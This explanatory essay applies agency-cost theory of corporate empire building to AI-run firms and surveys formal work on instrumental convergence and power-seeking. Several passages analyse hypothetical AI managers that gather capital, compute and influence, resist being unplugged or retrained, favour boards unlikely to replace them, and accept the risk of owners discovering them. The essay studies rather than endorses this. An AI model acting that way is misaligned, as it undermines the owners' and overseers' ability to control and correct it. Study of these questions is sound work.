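# Instrumental Resource Acquisition as a Cause of Expansion in AI-Run Firms

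## How do investors recognize a firm that expands for its managers' sake?

Empire building is the expansion of a firm beyond the size that serves its owners, for the benefit of the managers who run it. Economists have mostly explained it by managers' self-interest, such as the desire for higher pay or a safer job. An AI-run firm is one in which AI systems make the main decisions on investment, financing and operations, whoever legally owns it. Its owners are the people or bodies entitled to its surplus, usually shareholders. An AI system running a firm might not care about pay or prestige but still gather capital, computing power and influence, because these help with almost any goal. Whether investors would notice depends on what signs of empire building they look for now, and why.

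### Owners, managers and spare cash

Shareholders in a large company usually leave managers to decide what to build, whom to employ and how much of the earnings to pay out. The two groups want different things, and shareholders cannot watch everything managers do. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, analysed the resulting losses as agency costs, which are roughly what owners spend on monitoring managers plus the damage that monitoring fails to prevent.

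To judge whether an investment serves the owners, investors need to know the firm's cost of capital, which is the return they could expect from other investments of similar risk. If that return is 10%, $110 due in a year is worth $100 today, because $100 invested elsewhere would grow to $110. A project's net present value is the value today of all the cash it will bring in, minus what it costs. A project with a negative net present value makes the owners poorer, even if it turns a profit every year.

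Suppose a firm takes in $300 million of cash in a year and its owners require a 10% return. Projects worth more than they cost will absorb $200 million. The remaining $100 million is free cash flow, which is the cash left after the firm has funded every project with a positive net present value. Managers can pay it out through dividends or share buybacks, or they can retain it. Suppose they retain it and open a chain of branches that earns 6%, or $6 million a year, indefinitely. To owners who require 10%, that income is worth $6 million ÷ 0.10 = $60 million. The branches cost $100 million, so their net present value is minus $40 million. If the managers had paid out the $100 million, the owners could have earned $10 million a year on it elsewhere.

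Nothing in the accounts looks like a loss, though. Sales are up, the firm employs more people, and reported profit is $6 million higher every year, so an investor who watched only profits would think the managers had done well.

The financial press uses "free cash flow" more loosely, to mean operating cash flow minus capital spending, which anyone can calculate from the accounts. The economist's version depends on judging which projects were worth funding, and managers usually know more about that than shareholders do.

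### Jensen's argument

The standard account of why managers hold on to spare cash comes from the financial economist Michael Jensen. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, held that the conflict between managers and shareholders is especially severe in firms with a lot of free cash flow. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Managers gain from growth. A bigger firm puts more resources under their control, and their pay tends to rise with sales, so they have an incentive to expand past the size that is best for shareholders.
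2. A payout shrinks the resources they control.
3. A payout also makes it likelier that the firm will need outside money for its next project. Investment bankers and analysts then examine the firm, its management and its plans, and the price investors will pay for its securities makes their verdict public. Managers who finance projects from retained cash escape the examination, along with the risk that outside money will be expensive or unavailable.
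4. Competition is a weak corrective in the firms that matter most here. Rivals undercut a wasteful firm in an ordinary market. But large free cash flows tend to come from activities that earn rents, meaning returns above what the same resources could earn elsewhere, and the pressure from rivals is often weaker there.
5. Managers with spare cash therefore tend to keep it, and to spend it on projects that earn less than the cost of capital or let it drain away in inefficiency.

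Jensen's favoured remedy was debt, which binds managers to pay cash out on a schedule.

The argument applies only to firms with large cash flows and few good projects. Stulz (2025) points out in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* that managers whose existing assets bring in little cash have little ability to make expensive, dubious investments, because they would first have to raise the money from investors. The theory does not apply to a young company with more good ideas than cash.

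Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf made a respectable case that a financial cushion is valuable when managers know more about the firm than outside investors do. Jensen replied in *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers*, a fuller version from 1987, that this assumes managers who act for the shareholders. He pictured the alternative as a curve on which firm value peaks where free cash flow is zero and declines as free cash flow grows. A manager who cares about both firm value (through stock options, say) and having free cash flow will settle somewhere past the peak. The drop in value from the peak to that point is the agency cost of free cash flow.

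Jensen compared his predictions with 32 average share-price reactions to announcements about dividends, borrowing and share issues, and all but three matched. For example, prices rose 3.7% over two days when firms started paying dividends, fell 3.6% when they cut them, and fell 3.0% when industrial firms sold new common stock. The match is impressive but somewhat less decisive than it sounds, because a dividend cut can also be a sign that earnings are in trouble. Jensen himself thought the results seemed too good, given that the underlying studies had not separated firms with free cash flow from firms without it. He also reported a conflicting finding by John McConnell and Chris Muscarella that share prices rose on average when firms announced higher capital spending, in every industry except oil. He suggested that perhaps the firms making such announcements tended not to have free cash flow,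 which is plausible, but he did not test it.

Later research has generally supported the theory. DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Skinner reviewed the work on payouts and concluded that the need to distribute free cash flow, together with agency costs and the difficulty outsiders have in valuing a firm's securities, explains the main features of payout policy. However, *Financing Payouts* (Farre-Mensa, Michaely and Schmalz, 2025) stresses that firms often raise outside capital while paying out cash. This makes more sense if shareholders benefit from making managers return to the capital market, where investors scrutinize them, than if a payout is simply the cash left over after investment.

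### The oil companies

Jensen's main example was the American oil industry. The price of crude rose tenfold between 1973 and the end of the decade. Americans then used less oil, expectations of further price rises faded, and exploration costs and real interest rates went up. The industry had too much refining capacity and too many reserves, so it needed to shrink. It was still extremely profitable because the oil it already owned had become so valuable, but additional investment lost money.

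In 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion, 28% of the total for the 200 firms in a *Dun's Business Month* survey. They kept exploring for oil instead of paying out the excess cash. Bernard Picchi, an analyst at Salomon Brothers, studied 30 large oil firms and estimated that, for 1982–84, the oil the industry found or made recoverable was worth between less than 60 cents and about 90 cents per dollar spent, depending on the year and the method, assuming a 10% cost of capital. The low end is about as bad as the branches in the example above.

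The companies also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil acquired the retailer Marcor, Exxon bought the office-equipment maker Vydec, and Sohio, Arco and Amoco each bought a mining company. Jensen counted these among the least successful acquisitions of the decade, though he blamed this partly on bad luck, since the minerals industry collapsed.

Investors seem to have recognized when oil companies were expanding for their managers' sake. When oil companies announced more exploration between 1975 and 1981, their share prices fell. Phillips, Unocal and Arco later restructured, two of them under threat of takeover. They bought back between a quarter and about half of their shares and cut capital spending, and their market values rose by 20 to 35%. Diamond Shamrock instead cut its dividend by 43% and raised exploration spending by $100 million a year, and it lost 2% of its value on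 the day of the announcement.

This is strong evidence that the oil companies overinvested, but weaker evidence of why they did. Jensen listed several other causes. Organizations find it hard to drop practices that have worked for decades. High profits hid the need to retrench. Politicians were pressing the companies to put their earnings back into exploration, because the public wrongly believed that reserves were too low. An investor in 1984 could see cash coming in and poor projects going ahead, but could not tell whether the managers wanted a bigger company, feared Congress or had simply misread the market.

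### The usual warning signs

Investors work from patterns they can observe. A warning sign, which finance writers often call a red flag, is a pattern that raises the probability that a firm is not serving its owners. The usual ones are these:

| Warning sign | What an outsider can see | Why it arouses suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Excess cash | Cash and unused borrowing power well beyond foreseeable needs | Managers can spend it without asking anyone |
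| Low payouts | Small dividends and buybacks despite few good projects | Resources stay under managers' control |
| Poor acquisitions | The buyer's share price falls when it announces a deal | Buying firms is one way to avoid paying cash out |
| Unrelated diversification | Purchases far from the firm's own line of business | Managers have no special skill there |
| Growth in sales and headcount | Size rises faster than value per share | Growth brings managers power and pay |
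| Perquisites | Lavish offices, travel and benefits | Managers consume what belongs to the owners |
| Defences against removal | Rules that make a takeover or a change of management harder | Poor managers can stay in place |

The last row covers a variety of measures. *Corporate Wealth Maximization, Takeovers, and The Market for Corporate Control* (Stonehill and Dullum, 1990) lists the common American defences, including poison pills (devices that make a hostile purchase ruinously expensive), staggered board elections, and greenmail (buying out a hostile shareholder at a premium). Jensen regarded blocking takeover bids as the most suspect thing managers do. He made an exception for golden parachutes, the large severance payments owed to executives after a takeover, which on his reading of the evidence did not harm shareholders on average.

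The signs are more informative in combination than alone. Krishna Palepu compared 163 firms acquired in the 1970s with 256 that stayed independent, and found no significant difference in their holdings of liquid assets. A mismatch between growth and resources, such as slow growth with plenty of cash and little debt, did raise the chance of a takeover.

Payouts get particular attention because the sums are so large. *Dividend Policy, Agency Costs, and Earned Equity* (DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Stulz, 2004) calculates that if the 25 largest long-standing dividend payers in the United States had never paid dividends, they would have held $1.8 trillion in cash by 2002, or 51% of their total assets. They actually held $160 billion, or 6%. In the year to September 2025, companies in the S&P 500 paid shareholders a record $1.685 trillion, about three-fifths of it through buybacks (S&P Dow Jones Indices,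 *S&P 500 Q3 2025 Buybacks Post Modest 6.2% Gain to $249.0 Billion*, 2025).

Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, reported that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle returned 9.3% of their operating cash flow in the first nine months of 2026, down from 27.4% a year earlier. Their capital spending, mostly on AI, doubled to $556.9 billion and exceeded all the cash their businesses generated. Read mechanically, the table would count their low payouts against them, but whether they had any free cash flow in Jensen's sense depends on whether the new data centres are worth what they cost, which nobody yet knows. They also raised money from the market, as Jensen wanted such firms to do. Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter alone, so lenders at least had a chance to examine the plans.

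### Corporate wealth

A footnote in Jensen's 1986 article suggests that managers who expand a firm for their own sake may be after spending power rather than comfort and status. It cites Gordon Donaldson's study of 12 large Fortune 500 firms, which concluded that their managers were maximizing corporate wealth rather than the value of the firm. Donaldson defined corporate wealth as "the aggregate purchasing power available to management for strategic purposes" over a planning period. In practice that meant cash, credit and anything else management could use to obtain goods and services.

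Stonehill and Dullum describe the motives that Donaldson and his co-author Jay Lorsch found behind this at 12 mature American companies. The most important was the survival of the organization. This was partly self-interested, since survival included the managers keeping their own jobs. Managers also wanted the freedom to decide without interference, and enough self-sufficiency to operate without the full support of lenders or shareholders if necessary. They measured their own success by the organization's success, and none of the companies had a specific goal for its share price. Twelve companies are a small sample for a general claim, and Stonehill and Dullum suspected that some of them had changed their behavior after the takeovers of the 1980s.

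Still, these managers seem to have wanted money mainly for what it would let the organization do. Jensen's curve fits them as well as it fits managers who want personal luxuries, because it requires only that a manager value spare cash, whatever the reason. Jensen thought it natural for managers to want large resources as insulation from market uncertainty. An AI manager would have no use for personal luxuries, but it might have its own reasons to want that insulation.

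## Why would an agent with no liking for wealth gather capital, compute and influence?

An AI manager has a reason to want more resources if they would make its goal easier to achieve, whatever that goal is. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this argument about advanced AI systems in general in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He held that such systems would have several "drives" whatever their design, including a drive to gather resources. He defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

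*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot does not enjoy being rich, but it has a reason to get more computing power to run its algorithms and more money to spend on chess books and tutors. It even has a reason to break into computers and rob banks, because its goal gives no weight to anything except chess.

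The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An agent values its final goals for their own sake and pursues instrumental goals because they help with something else. Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, because these make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that nobody would normally say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, even though filing taxes keeps them out of trouble that would get in the way of most of what they want.

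Instrumental accumulation means gathering resources to achieve a further goal, without liking wealth or size for its own sake. An AI system could build up a firm's cash reserves in this way.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes two claims in Bostrom's thesis, that resources would help with many goals and that many agents would actually pursue them. The first is much easier to establish, because an agent that would benefit from resources may have other goals that rule out acquiring them.

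### What each resource lets an agent do

Suppose an AI system runs a parcel company, and its only final goal is that parcels arrive on time.

Capital is the most flexible of the three resources, because the agent can turn it into nearly anything that is for sale. It can buy vans, hire drivers, or build a second depot in case the first one floods. It can also hold the money until it knows which of these it needs. A company with reserves can survive a bad year that would bankrupt a company without them and end its deliveries. Omohundro adds that an agent has reason to acquire resources early, because it can then use them for longer and keep others from using them. So one might expect such an agent to start accumulating money before it has any particular use for it.

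Compute is computing power, whether the firm owns the chips or rents them. With more of it, the agent can compare more delivery routes, forecast demand better and run more copies of itself. Compute helps an AI manager more than a human one because the AI can also use it to reason better itself, which may improve every other decision it makes.

Even a modest goal might not stop an agent from accumulating resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it uses spare resources to verify that there are 32 and they meet the specification, and then it checks again. Each check is worth much less than the last, but the agent continues as long as it has nothing better to do.

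Influence is the ability to affect what other people decide. Whether parcels arrive on time depends on people outside the agent's control, such as the city council that sets delivery hours, the airport that allocates night slots, and the bank that might call in a loan. It also depends on the board, which can replace the AI system or change its instructions. Omohundro's chess robot resists anyone who tries to unplug it, because an unplugged robot wins no games. It also resists anyone who tries to make it care about checkers, because then it would play less chess. By the same reasoning, the parcel agent would have reason to reduce the risk that the owners' right to change the management poses to punctual delivery, and would prefer a board that is unlikely to replace it with a system that gives more weight to costs.

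If the agent instead cared only about cutting the company's emissions, or about developing a malaria vaccine that it hoped to fund from the parcel business, it would need some different things, but money, compute and friendly regulators would still help. An outsider who saw the agent collecting these resources could not tell from that alone what its final goal was. The goal does not have to be a bad one. An AI system that cared only about its owners' wealth would also want resources, although it would have a reason to hand them over whenever the owners could do more with them.

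The agent can also exchange one resource for another. Omohundro argues that a rational system would divide its resources among its parts so that a little more of a resource would add equally to its expected success in any part. An agent with plenty of cash and slow computers would therefore buy faster computers. This matters to investors because instrumental accumulation might take forms other than idle cash. An agent might hold little cash but have data centres and long-standing friendships with regulators.

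### Taking resources from places the agent does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into a mathematical model, which works like this:

1. The world consists of separate regions, each of which is in some state.
2. The agent has a pool of resources. At every step it divides some or all of them among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on what it has put there.
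3. An action can use resources up or produce more of them. Whatever comes out goes back into the pool.
4. When the agent stops, it gives each region a score that depends on the region's final state, and adds up the scores. It follows the plan that leads to the highest total.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent often would not leave a region alone even if it is indifferent to that region, meaning that it gives the region the same score whatever happens there. They call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it needs some resources but causes no permanent loss of them. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually return the energy that went into making them.

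Suppose the indifferent region contains a cheap lunch that needs only resources the agent is not using elsewhere. Then at least one of the agent's best plans includes extracting resources from that region. If those resources would also make possible a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, then all of its best plans include extracting resources there. An agent that cares slightly about the region may still do this. If the region's state can change the agent's total by at most 2 points, and the extra resources would add 3 points elsewhere, the agent takes the resources.

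A toy world made of bits illustrates why an agent would use resources it does not value. The agent wants as many 1s as possible. Flipping a 0 to a 1 takes one unit of energy, and the agent can gain one unit by permanently destroying a bit, which is called burning it. In a region whose bits it does not value, the agent burns all of them or all but one, provided there are enough 0s elsewhere to use the energy on. In a region whose bits it does value, it flips or burns almost every 0. Anyone who liked the region as it was would be disappointed in both cases.

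For a firm, the regions might be lines of business. The parcel agent has no interest in car parks, but it has a reason to go into them if they pay for themselves and it can spend the proceeds on vans. To outsiders this would look like unrelated diversification, a common warning sign of empire building, even though the agent would have no wish to run a bigger company.

Owners might welcome profitable car parks, but the agent may accept less profitable ones than they would. Owners compare a project's return with the cost of capital, whereas the agent may only require the project to return what it used. The branches in the earlier example were a bad investment for the owners, but they would return their $100 million cost in about 17 years. An agent that cared only about what it could eventually do with the money would count everything after that as a gain, unless it had a better use for the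 $100 million in the meantime. Paying the money to the owners would not be a better use unless the agent cared about them or needed something from them.

In the model, the agent trades and cooperates with others only while this brings in more than force or other means would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it is reasonable to expect trade to bring in more, but only while the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. A firm that has to answer to courts would usually gain more by buying than by stealing.

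They acknowledge that the model is very simple. Its agent always finds the best plan, however hard the search would be in reality. The agent is also separate from the world it acts on, which makes it awkward to represent damage to the agent or improvements to its thinking. It can handle rivals only because it can predict the results of its actions, whether or not rivals are present. It would therefore be unwise to use the model to predict what a particular AI system will do.

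### Keeping options open

In a second formal version of the argument, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) kept the environment fixed and asked which actions would be best under most of the goals an agent might have.

The paper uses the standard model of reinforcement learning, the training of AI systems by reward. The world is in one of a finite number of states, and each action moves it to another state with known probabilities. A reward function gives every state a number, and a discount rate determines how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. In every state, an optimal policy picks the action that leads to the greatest total reward.

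Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent that starts there could do, on average, across many reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the one it chose gets the higher of two rewards, which averages 2/3. With three states, the average is 3/4. More options mean more power, though each new option adds less than the last.

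The exact definition, for a state s, is

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V(s) − R(s)].

Here V(s) is the greatest total reward the agent can expect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, and γ is the weight on a reward that comes one step later. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward the agent cannot affect, and the fraction in front rescales the result to a single step's reward.

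To establish what holds for "most" reward functions, they shuffle the rewards. Suppose going left leads only to end state A, and going right leads to a choice between B and C. Rewards of 1, 0.4 and 0 can be assigned to the three end states in six ways. The best reward is at A in two of these and at B or C in the other four, so going right is best four times out of six.

Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if the possibilities on the right include a copy of those on the left, then, under some conditions on how the two sides connect, going right is optimal for at least as many shufflings of any reward function as going left. They also prove that agents that maximize their average reward over the very long run tend to end up in the part of the world that offers more places to settle, and so tend to avoid being shut down. In Pac-Man, for example, death leads to a single "game over"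 screen, whereas staying alive keeps thousands of other possibilities within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

This reasoning might apply to a firm. For the agent, bankruptcy or dismissal is rather like the "game over" screen, and cash keeps more possibilities open than a refinery does. But the theorems are about options. Turner and colleagues conjecture but do not prove that, for agents that give later rewards nearly the same weight as earlier ones, optimal policies accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They add that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking policies disempower others. Owners would most want to know this, since they benefit from a manager who keeps options open without disempowering them.

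Turner and colleagues also construct a small environment in which the more powerful position is a detour for most reward functions, so it is not true by definition that seeking power is optimal. Another limit is that the policies AI systems learn in practice are rarely optimal.

### Power as a larger set of lotteries

The earlier theorems depend on a particular kind of goal or environment, so they only weakly support a thesis about a wide range of goals and situations. The philosopher Christian Tarsney wanted a version that assumed less, and used decision trees instead in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025).

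A decision tree is a diagram in which the agent chooses the path at some branching points and chance decides at others, with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes, with at least three in the tree. A strategy is a plan for what the agent will do at each of its choices, and it may include tossing a coin. Each strategy gives every outcome a definite probability, and Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. Each position in the tree therefore has a set of lotteries, one for each strategy the agent could follow from there. Roughly, an agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries.

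Tarsney assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. Such an agent gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1, called a utility, and picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, defended a similar assumption by arguing that other agents exploit anyone whose preferences are inconsistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep moving between the three cities, wasting time and energy. Tarsney is sceptical of such arguments. He adopts the assumption because it is standard, and admits that it is substantive.

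Nobody knows what final goals a future AI system will have. To represent this ignorance, Tarsney imagines an agent with a randomly generated utility function. The process that generates it must meet three conditions:

- **Symmetry.** Swapping utilities between outcomes makes no difference to how likely a utility function is, so no outcome has an advantage in advance.
- **Regularity.** Every region of possible utility functions, however small, has some chance of containing the agent's.
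- **Non-uniformity.** There is zero probability that the agent values all outcomes equally, since such an agent would in effect have no goal.

Suppose this random agent must choose between two positions, one of which ranks higher on some scale, such as power. Tarsney calls the scale weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one. The scale is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher position, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. Each of these must hold for every process that meets the three conditions.

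His first positive result (Proposition 1) concerns a position that offers all the lotteries of another position and some more. He proves that power in this sense is strictly convergent. The agent cannot do worse in the larger position, because anything it could do in the smaller one is still available. For some utility functions, one of the extra lotteries beats everything in the smaller set, and regularity gives those utility functions a positive probability. The convergence is not absolute, because other utility functions leave the agent indifferent to the extra lotteries, as an agent that does not care about Iceland would be to a permit to fly parcels there.

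Survival usually gives an agent more options. A destroyed agent cannot act, so it faces a single lottery over outcomes. An agent that survives can normally get that same lottery by choosing not to act, and it can choose others too.

Proposition 2 is stronger. It concerns a position whose set of lotteries contains the other position's set wholly in its interior. Power in this sense is absolutely convergent, meaning that every agent that is not indifferent among the outcomes prefers the larger position. The larger set extends in every direction around such an agent's best lottery in the smaller set, so the agent can improve on that lottery by shifting a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

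### What the agent would risk

An agent that strictly prefers a position with more options will give something up to reach it. The preference may sound trivial, and Tarsney agrees that the proofs are elementary. A worked example gives an idea of how much the agent will give up.

Suppose that with few resources, the agent can give any one of three outcomes a probability of 0.5, leaving 0.25 for each of the others. With more resources, it can give any one of them 0.7, leaving 0.15 for each of the others. At either resource level, it can also randomize to get any mixture of the available lotteries. Proposition 2 applies here because the set of lotteries available with few resources lies strictly inside the set available with more. With few resources, every outcome has a probability of at least 0.25 whatever the agent does, while with more resources the agent can lower that minimum to 0.15.

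Say the agent's utilities for the three outcomes are 1, 0.4 and 0. It will aim for the first outcome in either case, and its expected utility is:

- with few resources, 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.60
- with more resources, 0.7 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.76

Suppose that trying to get the resources has a probability p of leading to the worst outcome. That outcome is worth 0, so trying has an expected utility of (1 − p) × 0.76. This is higher than 0.60 when p is below 1 − 0.60/0.76, or about 0.21, so the agent would accept a risk of up to about 21% to get the resources.

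The gain is positive whatever the agent's utilities are, unless it is indifferent among the three outcomes. Let b be the utility of the agent's favourite outcome and m the average utility of the other two. Its expected utility is 0.5b + 0.5m with few resources and 0.7b + 0.3m with more, so it gains 0.2 × (b − m). Since b is the highest utility, it is greater than m unless all three utilities are equal.

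The risk that an agent would accept does depend on its utilities:

| Utilities of the three outcomes | Expected utility with few resources | Expected utility with more | Greatest acceptable risk of the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 29% |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 21% |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 12% |

Only the relative spacing of utilities affects an agent's choices, so we can set the utility of the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. The middle outcome then falls between them, so the top and bottom rows are the extremes. With these probabilities, every agent that cares which outcome it gets would run a risk of more than 11%, and the agents that are hardest to please would run a risk of more than 28%. These are quite large risks for an agent with no liking for wealth if the worst outcome is that its owners discover what it is doing and replace it.

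The probabilities are invented, and a smaller improvement would justify a smaller risk. If the agent in the middle row already had the larger resources, adding more might raise the probability of its favourite outcome only from 0.7 to 0.75, leaving 0.125 for each of the others. Its expected utility would then rise from 0.76 to 0.80, and it would accept a risk of only 5% to get them. If each addition of resources helps less than the last, as with the 32 paperclips, the agent will always want more but will soon be unwilling to risk or give up much for them.

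### How well capital, compute and influence fit

Tarsney suggests money, energy and compute as examples of Proposition 2, because an agent with more of them may be more likely to succeed at whatever it tries. Most other assets are useful for only some purposes. A refinery would greatly help an agent produce petrol but would be of little use for curing malaria, unless the agent could sell it. Money is useful for more purposes because the agent can exchange it for whatever its goal requires. Compute is too, because it allows better planning, which can help with almost any task.

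Even so, Tarsney says that treating such resources as useful for every end involves "quite a bit of idealization". If an agent can always give its money away, it loses nothing by having some, and Proposition 1 may be enough. Proposition 2 requires that more money improve the agent's chances of every outcome it might want, and money does not buy some outcomes. An agent whose goal is for the company to stay small, or for its owners to feel that they are in charge, may come no closer to that goal by building up reserves. Acquiring money can also remove options. If the parcel agent borrows heavily, its lenders may forbid it to sell the depots, and then its new set of lotteries no longer contains the old one.

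Influence fits the idea of an instrumental resource less well than money or compute, since it depends on what other people will accept. It need not come at their expense. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that they would go along with any toppings one of them suggested, so each has complete power over the pizza. But when people want different things and will not defer to each other, one of them can be sure of getting their way only if the others cannot prevent it. An AI manager and its owners would be in that position if they disagreed about how to use the firm's cash.

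Most real choices involve trade-offs, so one position rarely offers everything that another does. Tarsney also considers a looser sense of power, which depends on how wide a range of lotteries the agent has, regardless of which outcomes they involve. In this sense, one position is more powerful than another if the outcomes can be relabelled so that the second position's lotteries lie strictly inside the first's. Proposition 4 is that this kind of power is strictly convergent.

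He gives an example with four outcomes. One option lets the agent choose between the first two, and the other is a coin toss between the last two. An agent that prefers both of the last two outcomes to the first two will take the coin toss, so the convergence is not absolute. But if the utilities are 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 in some order, there are six possible pairs the agent could be given to choose from. Choosing beats the coin toss for four of those pairs, including all three that contain the agent's favourite outcome.

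An investor who knew nothing about an AI manager's final goal could therefore still reasonably guess some of its decisions. If offered a flexible position and a similar but more rigid one, the manager would be more likely to take the flexible one. Tarsney does not calculate how much more likely, which would require knowing more about where the agent's goals come from. He also proves that no convergent ranking can cover every pair of positions.

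## When does the argument fail to predict accumulation?

Critics of instrumental convergence have mostly treated it as an argument that AI systems will take over the world. An investor who wants to know whether an AI manager will keep too much of a firm's cash needs to establish much less, so some of the critics' objections are much weaker when applied to a firm. Their objections about the agent's goals and the price of getting resources matter a great deal.

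### Robbing a bank and retaining earnings

Thorstad points out that an agent may find resources useful without pursuing them. He adds that the argument for catastrophe requires a far stronger claim, that many agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

His example is money. He has many uses for it and hopes his employer will keep paying him every month. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because they would fail and partly because the idea doesn't appeal to most people.

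Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that nobody can infer whether an agent will protect itself without knowing all its final goals and how much weight it gives each one. The same applies to whether it will accumulate money. A parcel delivery agent that cared about its owners' wishes as well as punctuality might give them cash it could have used to make deliveries slightly more punctual.

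The best reply is that some ways of getting resources hardly conflict with an agent's other goals. Robbing a bank violates nearly everything a decent person values, but retaining earnings is legal, and boards leave much of the decision to managers. The oil executives of the 1980s would presumably not have robbed a bank either, yet they spent billions that their shareholders could have used better. So the bank example weakens the claim about catastrophe more than the claim that an AI manager would retain $100 million too much.

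Excess cash can be a warning sign even if only a modest version of the claim that agents will pursue resources is true. Suppose an investor thinks that one AI-run firm in ten is not serving its owners. If 60% of those firms hold excess cash and 30% of the others do, finding excess cash at a firm raises the probability that it is not serving its owners from 10% to about 18%. The investor does not have to believe that the manager would do anything to get resources, or even that it probably hoards them.

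The figures for the two groups do have to differ, though. If convergence led every AI manager to hoard, including those that served their owners well, both figures might be 60%, and excess cash would leave the probability at 10%. The argument could therefore be useless to an investor either because it is too weak to predict accumulation or because it predicts accumulation for every AI manager.

### Counting possible goals

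Turner and colleagues' theorems concern what would be optimal for most ways of shuffling rewards among states. Their conclusion about shutdown depends on representing shutdown as a single state that leads nowhere else. Thorstad replaces that state with a large network he calls Dreamland. The agent can move between any two states in Dreamland in one step but can never leave. Each state represents a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

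If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. By the same theorem, entering Dreamland is optimal for at least as many shufflings as staying out. A defender of the argument could accept this and conclude that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers could remove the danger by telling their systems about it. The defender could instead say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike and would value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer. However, if a thousand states can be worth no more to an agent than one, the fact that shutdown is only one state gives little reason to expect agents to avoid it.

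It seems right to count only options that differ in something the agent cares about. A parcel company can arrange its filing cabinets in many ways without giving its AI manager any more control over whether parcels arrive on time, whereas another $10 million makes a real difference to what it can deliver. But to count this way, an investor has to know something about the agent's goal, so the prediction no longer follows from ignorance of that goal alone.

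Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on its actual rewards, not on shuffled versions of them. An agent that gives shutdown a reward of 3 and every other outcome at most 2 will shut itself down, even if most shufflings of those rewards would lead it to stay on. The shufflings matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would make most shufflings of his values favour a crime, but it would not make him more likely to commit one. His upbringing did not give him random values, and developers do not choose an AI system's goals at random either.

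One reply is that training can lead an agent to value a means to its intended goal. Thorstad himself mentions an agent that Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues trained to open chests with keys. It came to value collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful it gathered them and ignored the chests. An AI system trained to run firms in which more cash usually meant more success might similarly come to value cash. The effect on the firm's balance sheet would be the same as with instrumental accumulation, although the system would want cash for its own sake.

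Thorstad thinks more capable systems are much less prone to such mistakes. He asked GPT-4o about collecting keys and leaving the chests shut, and it rejected the idea as inefficient. The answer is some evidence that the model understood the task, but weak evidence about what a model would do after years of being rewarded for building up a firm's reserves.

Analyzing a firm may not require counting all possible goals, because owners give the AI system a mandate, and almost every commercial mandate requires money. An investor can ask what follows from goals close to that mandate and leave aside unrelated ones.

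### Biases toward some choices

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI system's desires are random and asks what a rational agent with such desires would do. He assigns a number to each way the world could turn out, measuring how well it satisfies the agent's desires. The numbers aren't known in advance, but they are independent of each other and have the same expected value, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it.

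Tarsney's agent cares only about the outcome, while Gallow allows the agent to care about how it reaches the outcome too. For example, a firm might have the same $100 million whether it cut its dividend or sold shares, but Gallow's agent might much prefer one route to the other.

In a single decision between two options, with nothing further to decide afterwards, Gallow's random agent is exactly as likely to prefer one option as the other. With three options, each has at least a 25% chance of being chosen, and with four, at least 12.5%. Gallow finds that the agent does have three biases:

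- It tends to favour options that leave less to chance.
- In many decisions it tends to keep its present desires.
- It tends to favour options that allow it more choices later.

He finds no general bias toward gathering resources, and the biases he does find may be small. In one of his examples, three options differ in how much they leave to chance, and the agent's probabilities of choosing them are about 38%, 33% and 29%. Even a large bias doesn't necessarily make any particular choice likely. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either.

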